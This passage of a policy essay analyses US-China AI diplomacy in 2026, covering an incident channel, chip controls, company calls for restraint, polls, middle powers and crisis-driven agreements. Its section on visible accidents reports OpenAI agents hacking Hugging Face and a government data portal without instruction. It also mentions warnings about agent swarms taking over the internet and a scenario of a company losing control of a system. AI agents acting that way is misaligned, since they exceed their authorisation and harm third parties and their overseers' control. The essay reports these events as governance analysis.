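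War on the Rocks (2026), a publication on defence and strategy, classes the September steps as confidence-building measures, which are non-binding actions that rivals take to avoid misunderstandings. The September steps include no verification or enforcement, do not restrain either country's AI development, and leave the balance of power unchanged.

Cold War precedents are somewhat encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 the two governments agreed on rules for avoiding incidents at sea. The hotline led in 1987 to permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 the two countries extended the centres' work to cyber crises. Such measures can therefore grow, but these took fifty years to do so. They are also easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023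 when it stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that one of these agreements called for.

An incident channel would make some of the proposed arrangements safer. If rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects, being able to explain an accident quickly could prevent a war. If one government discovered a danger with weeks to act, it could use the channel to warn the other. But neither government has promised to shut anything down after receiving a warning, so the channel would help stabilisation only by saving time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

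#### Who opposes a wider regime

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). In Shenzhen he went further and opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology (Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026)). But around the same time he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he later announced "joint guardrails". These remarks rule out a body in which other countries could outvote the United States, but leave room for a deal between two leaders. If Trump accepted any restraint, he would favour something like the two-power council over the worldwide regime.

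China's government speaks much more warmly of a wider regime. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in a "fairer and more equitable" system, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China gives up little by saying this while the UN has no power over its companies. The ministry responded to American calls for a slowdown by condemning "fear-mongering" and urging open and inclusive development (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). China's latest five-year plan includes the goal of seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. None of this suggests that Beijing would let a UN majority stop a Chinese training run.

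Both governments also encourage developers to publish their models. Xi presents China as a pioneer of open-source AI, and Bessent told Congress that he wants more open models so that the large companies cannot dominate the field (Yeni Şafak's *US balancing AI innovation and safety in race with China*). Publishing models makes stabilisation harder, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

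#### Whether the American lead helps

Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Chan thinks the lead helps on the American side too, because it makes Trump confident enough to approve talks. If both are right, talks would become harder as China caught up. Zaidi and Dafoe, however, suggest that equals would have found it easier to bargain in 1946. The two views may apply to different stages, since a leader can talk at little risk but a follower has little reason to sign anything that keeps it behind.

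Chip controls are an example of this conflict. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier safety could look like for a country denied frontier computing power. American experts disagree about how to handle the controls. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under President Biden, thinks Beijing sees the talks as a chance to win concessions, and he wants tighter controls alongside them. Others say a dialogue requires looser ones (Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*).

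American controls on chips help keep them where American officials can count them, which a halt would require. They also encourage China to build a supply chain that nobody outside China can inspect or cut off. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, so the first effect may matter more for now. That lag would give the two governments some years to turn American control of chips into joint control, if they wanted to.

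The détente may not last that long. Analysts who spoke to CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Company interests

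In September the heads of the leading American AI companies asked for restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Amodei and Altman then argued for oversight at the UN, just as Trump was rejecting it there (Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

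Companies can have good reason to ask governments to restrain them. In an invented example, a company would lose 30 in profit to its competitors by pausing alone for six months, but only 5 if everyone paused. It values the added safety of a general pause at 15, and of pausing alone at 2, because the others would carry on. Overall, the company would gain 10 from a general pause and lose 28 by pausing alone, so it would sincerely support a rule that bound everyone but refuse to pause first.

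A company that wanted to keep its lead would ask for the same rule. Bessent suspects the large companies of this, and told Congress that their "regulatory capture" would stop innovation. His objection is reasonable for rules that cost every company the same, since a $10 million licence would ruin a start-up but hardly affect a large company. It is much weaker against a cap that applies only to the largest training runs, which start-ups cannot afford. The leading companies' willingness to accept such a cap would be better evidence of their motives than their essays.

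Amodei's proposal also shows how a company's call for restraint can strengthen the rivalry that prevents restraint. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and that the United States should keep restricting chip sales. China's state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", a predictable reaction to a plan that asks China to slow down while it is behind.

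The White House Accord, under which leading AI companies agreed in September to internal controls and outside auditors, is voluntary, so a company could drop its promises as soon as they became expensive. It also covers only American companies. For both reasons, it supports neither stabilisation nor a global regime for now. Auditors who learn how a frontier company works could still be useful later, if governments made the checks compulsory and gave the auditors someone to report to.

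#### Trillions of dollars

Trump has said he is open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The companies' strongest argument in Washington is the money that regulation could cost, and we can say roughly when policymakers should accept it.

American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that rate, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $3,400 trillion. A $2 trillion rule would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all by about 0.06 percentage points. Scher and colleagues use a 10% risk of extinction in their case for a halt. Someone who put the risk at a hundredth of that, or 0.1%, and thought the rule would remove most of it should accept the cost.

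The calculation leaves out the lives AI might save, which could matter a great deal if the delay were long. It also assumes the rule would work. A rule that only moved development to China might cost as much without reducing the risk. The sum of money is therefore less decisive than it sounds, and the argument still depends on whether governments believe in the danger and expect their rivals to stop too.

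### Visible accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. These were real intrusions that nobody had told the agents to carry out, so they are much better evidence of loss of control than a thought experiment. However, they caused limited harm and do not show how a far more capable system would behave.

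The accidents gave Washington and Beijing a practical reason to set up their incident channel. Christopher LaRoche pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese systems, it was unclear how Washington could convince Beijing that this was not an attack. After the September summit, Bessent said future talks could cover agents nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

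Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue in May, before the summer's accidental intrusions. The worry in the news at that time was Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software and led banks to rush to repair it. The accidents came between the agreement to talk and the agreement on a channel, so at most they gave the two governments a better idea of what to discuss.

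Other official measures consisted of questions, warnings and defensive work, none of which stops anyone from training a more dangerous model. An Australian inquiry called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, the Express Tribune reported. At the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of agents "going rogue" and asked the leading AI countries to share information about new dangers. The US Treasury had already been working with banks for months on their defences against AI, and set up a clearinghouse, Project Gold Eagle, for what it learned.

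Governments seem to have chosen the easiest remedy for the harm they had just seen. Better cyber defences and a hotline are natural responses to an intrusion by software, much as rules for ships are to a close call at sea. Accidents therefore do more for stabilisation than for a wider regime, because they create demand for fast warnings and quick shutdowns but hardly any for a new international voting system. Governments can, however, meet that demand with measures that fall well short of an ability to stop development everywhere.

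Military accidents could have a stronger effect, because both governments fear a war that neither chose. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly led to war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during an American operation against Iran. Researchers have also found that some language models tend to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. These dangers explain why the one new understanding from Shenzhen was about military decisions. The same dangers push states towards rules on how they use AI, which would not affect the race to build it.

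### Public and expert opinion

The best-known public demand for restraint is the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, also sponsored a poll of 2,000 American adults that autumn. Of those polled, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development with little regulation.

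With a sample that size, the margin of error is only about two percentage points, so the wording matters more than chance. The 64% combines people who want proof of safety first with people who want superhuman AI never to exist, and these groups would disagree about when a halt should end. Few people would object to AI being "proven safe and controllable", and the answers might have been different if the question had mentioned medical treatments arriving later or China continuing development. The sponsor campaigns for a ban, so other polls with different wording would be useful, though the gap between 64% and 5% is too wide for a slight bias to explain.

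A majority in a poll influences governments only if people vote on the issue, and some politicians seem to expect that they will. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the three people who proposed deterrence by sabotage, published an essay warning that humans could hardly stay in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted it and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, without waiting for 2027.

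If Congress passed such a law, it would bind the companies that lead the race but not their Chinese competitors. That would be a unilateral pause rather than stabilisation, and it would help mainly if the US government spent the time negotiating. Public opinion therefore pushes towards stopping, but most people who want to stop have not been asked who should stop or who should decide when to start again, so campaigners who prefer a global regime would have to win support for it separately.

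Chinese public opinion has no comparable route into policy, since voters cannot replace the government. Warnings may carry more weight there when they come from inside the state. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. He probably counts threats to the Communist Party among those risks, as well as threats to humanity, so Chinese and American officials could both call for "AI safety" while worrying about different things.

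### Middle powers

Countries that cannot win the race have the clearest interest in restraining it, and some of them control things the racers need. It is unclear whether they can use that control without hurting themselves more than they hurt a great power.

In November, nine countries joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains: the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. All of them take part in Pax Silica, an American initiative that began in December 2025.

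A promise to catch smugglers helps stabilisation because inspectors need to know where chips have gone to rule out a hidden data centre. Customs officers in Singapore or Dubai can learn things that satellites cannot detect. But the group serves American policy and China is not a member. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. The declaration therefore helps one side track chips but makes it slightly harder to set up a system that both sides trust.

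The members also lack some of the most important levers, because they do not include the Netherlands or Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based. A coalition of middle powers that wanted to restrain Washington as well as Beijing would need at least one of them, but both depend heavily on the United States for their security. They have real leverage over China because Washington supports its use, but their leverage over the United States is mostly untested.

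Gulf states have a different kind of leverage because they offer money, land and electricity for data centres, but it may not last. After Shenzhen, Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad, though he admitted he had not yet discussed this with his advisers (TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*). If he did, more of the world's chips would be in the United States, which would make them easier for the American government to shut down and harder for anyone else to. The ban would also rule out Plan A's idea of placing American data centres in Mongolia.

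Middle powers would do best to bargain while a great power still needs something from them. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, for example, could agree to help track chips only if they can inspect American data centres as well as Chinese ones. Each supplies something that is hard to replace, so a joint refusal would hurt the United States. If they negotiated separately, each would fear that the others would settle for less. Middle powers acting together could be the strongest force for a wider regime, since they are the only group with both an interest in it and something to withhold. So far they have mainly used their position to support one of the rivals.

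### Whether agreement needs a crisis

In March 2026 Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, argued that binding cooperation on AI may need a crisis. Events in the eight months since then fit this view. Polls, minor accidents and warnings from company heads have produced talks and promises, but no government has accepted a limit it would not have chosen for itself.

History supports the modest claim that a crisis can make governments willing to consider something new, though they may still want different things. The Cuban Missile Crisis brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and within a year they had set up a hotline. The hotline helped them communicate faster, but both countries went on building weapons. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but it did not persuade Stalin to accept the plan.

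A crisis would also have to be the right size to push states toward restraint. If it were too small, governments would hold hearings and do little else, and if it were too large, nobody would be left to negotiate. AI may not produce a crisis between these extremes if the first system that could cause a frightening accident could also stop anyone from responding to it.

Much would depend on whom people blamed. The examples below are invented.

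| Crisis | Likely first reaction | What it would encourage |
|---|---|---|
| American agents accidentally disable a Chinese port | Beijing suspects an attack | A better incident channel, or retaliation |
| Criminals attack American banks with a Chinese open-weight model | Washington blames Beijing | Tighter chip controls and a faster race |
| A false AI warning brings two navies close to war | Both governments are alarmed | Rules on military use |
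| A company loses control of a system and admits it | Both governments fear the same thing | A halt, if the means are ready |

Only the last crisis clearly favours stabilisation. The second could speed up the race, as Bessent has already treated attacks with Chinese models as a reason for American companies to move faster. Trump's announcement about data centres shows how quickly a leader acting alone can propose a drastic measure, even without a crisis.

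By a rough calculation, preparation might more than double the chance that a crisis leads to an agreement. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a serious but survivable crisis happens in time, a 50% chance that both governments then see it as a shared danger, and a 50% chance that they finish an agreement before their attention fades. The chance of getting an agreement this way is 15%. A working channel for explaining accidents might raise the chance that they see a shared danger to 70%, and a draft treaty with tested inspections might raise the chance that they finish in time to 80%. The overall chance would then be about 34%. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why Chatham House's argument is a poor reason to wait, since most of what would help turn a crisis into an agreement has to exist beforehand.

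An agreement made in a crisis would probably look like the two-power council, because there would be no time to negotiate seats and votes for other countries. Those countries would have their best chance to change this in the first weeks, when the two powers needed their help to find chips and close data centres. They could demand a vote on renewing any emergency halt, and would be more likely to get it if they had agreed on the wording beforehand.
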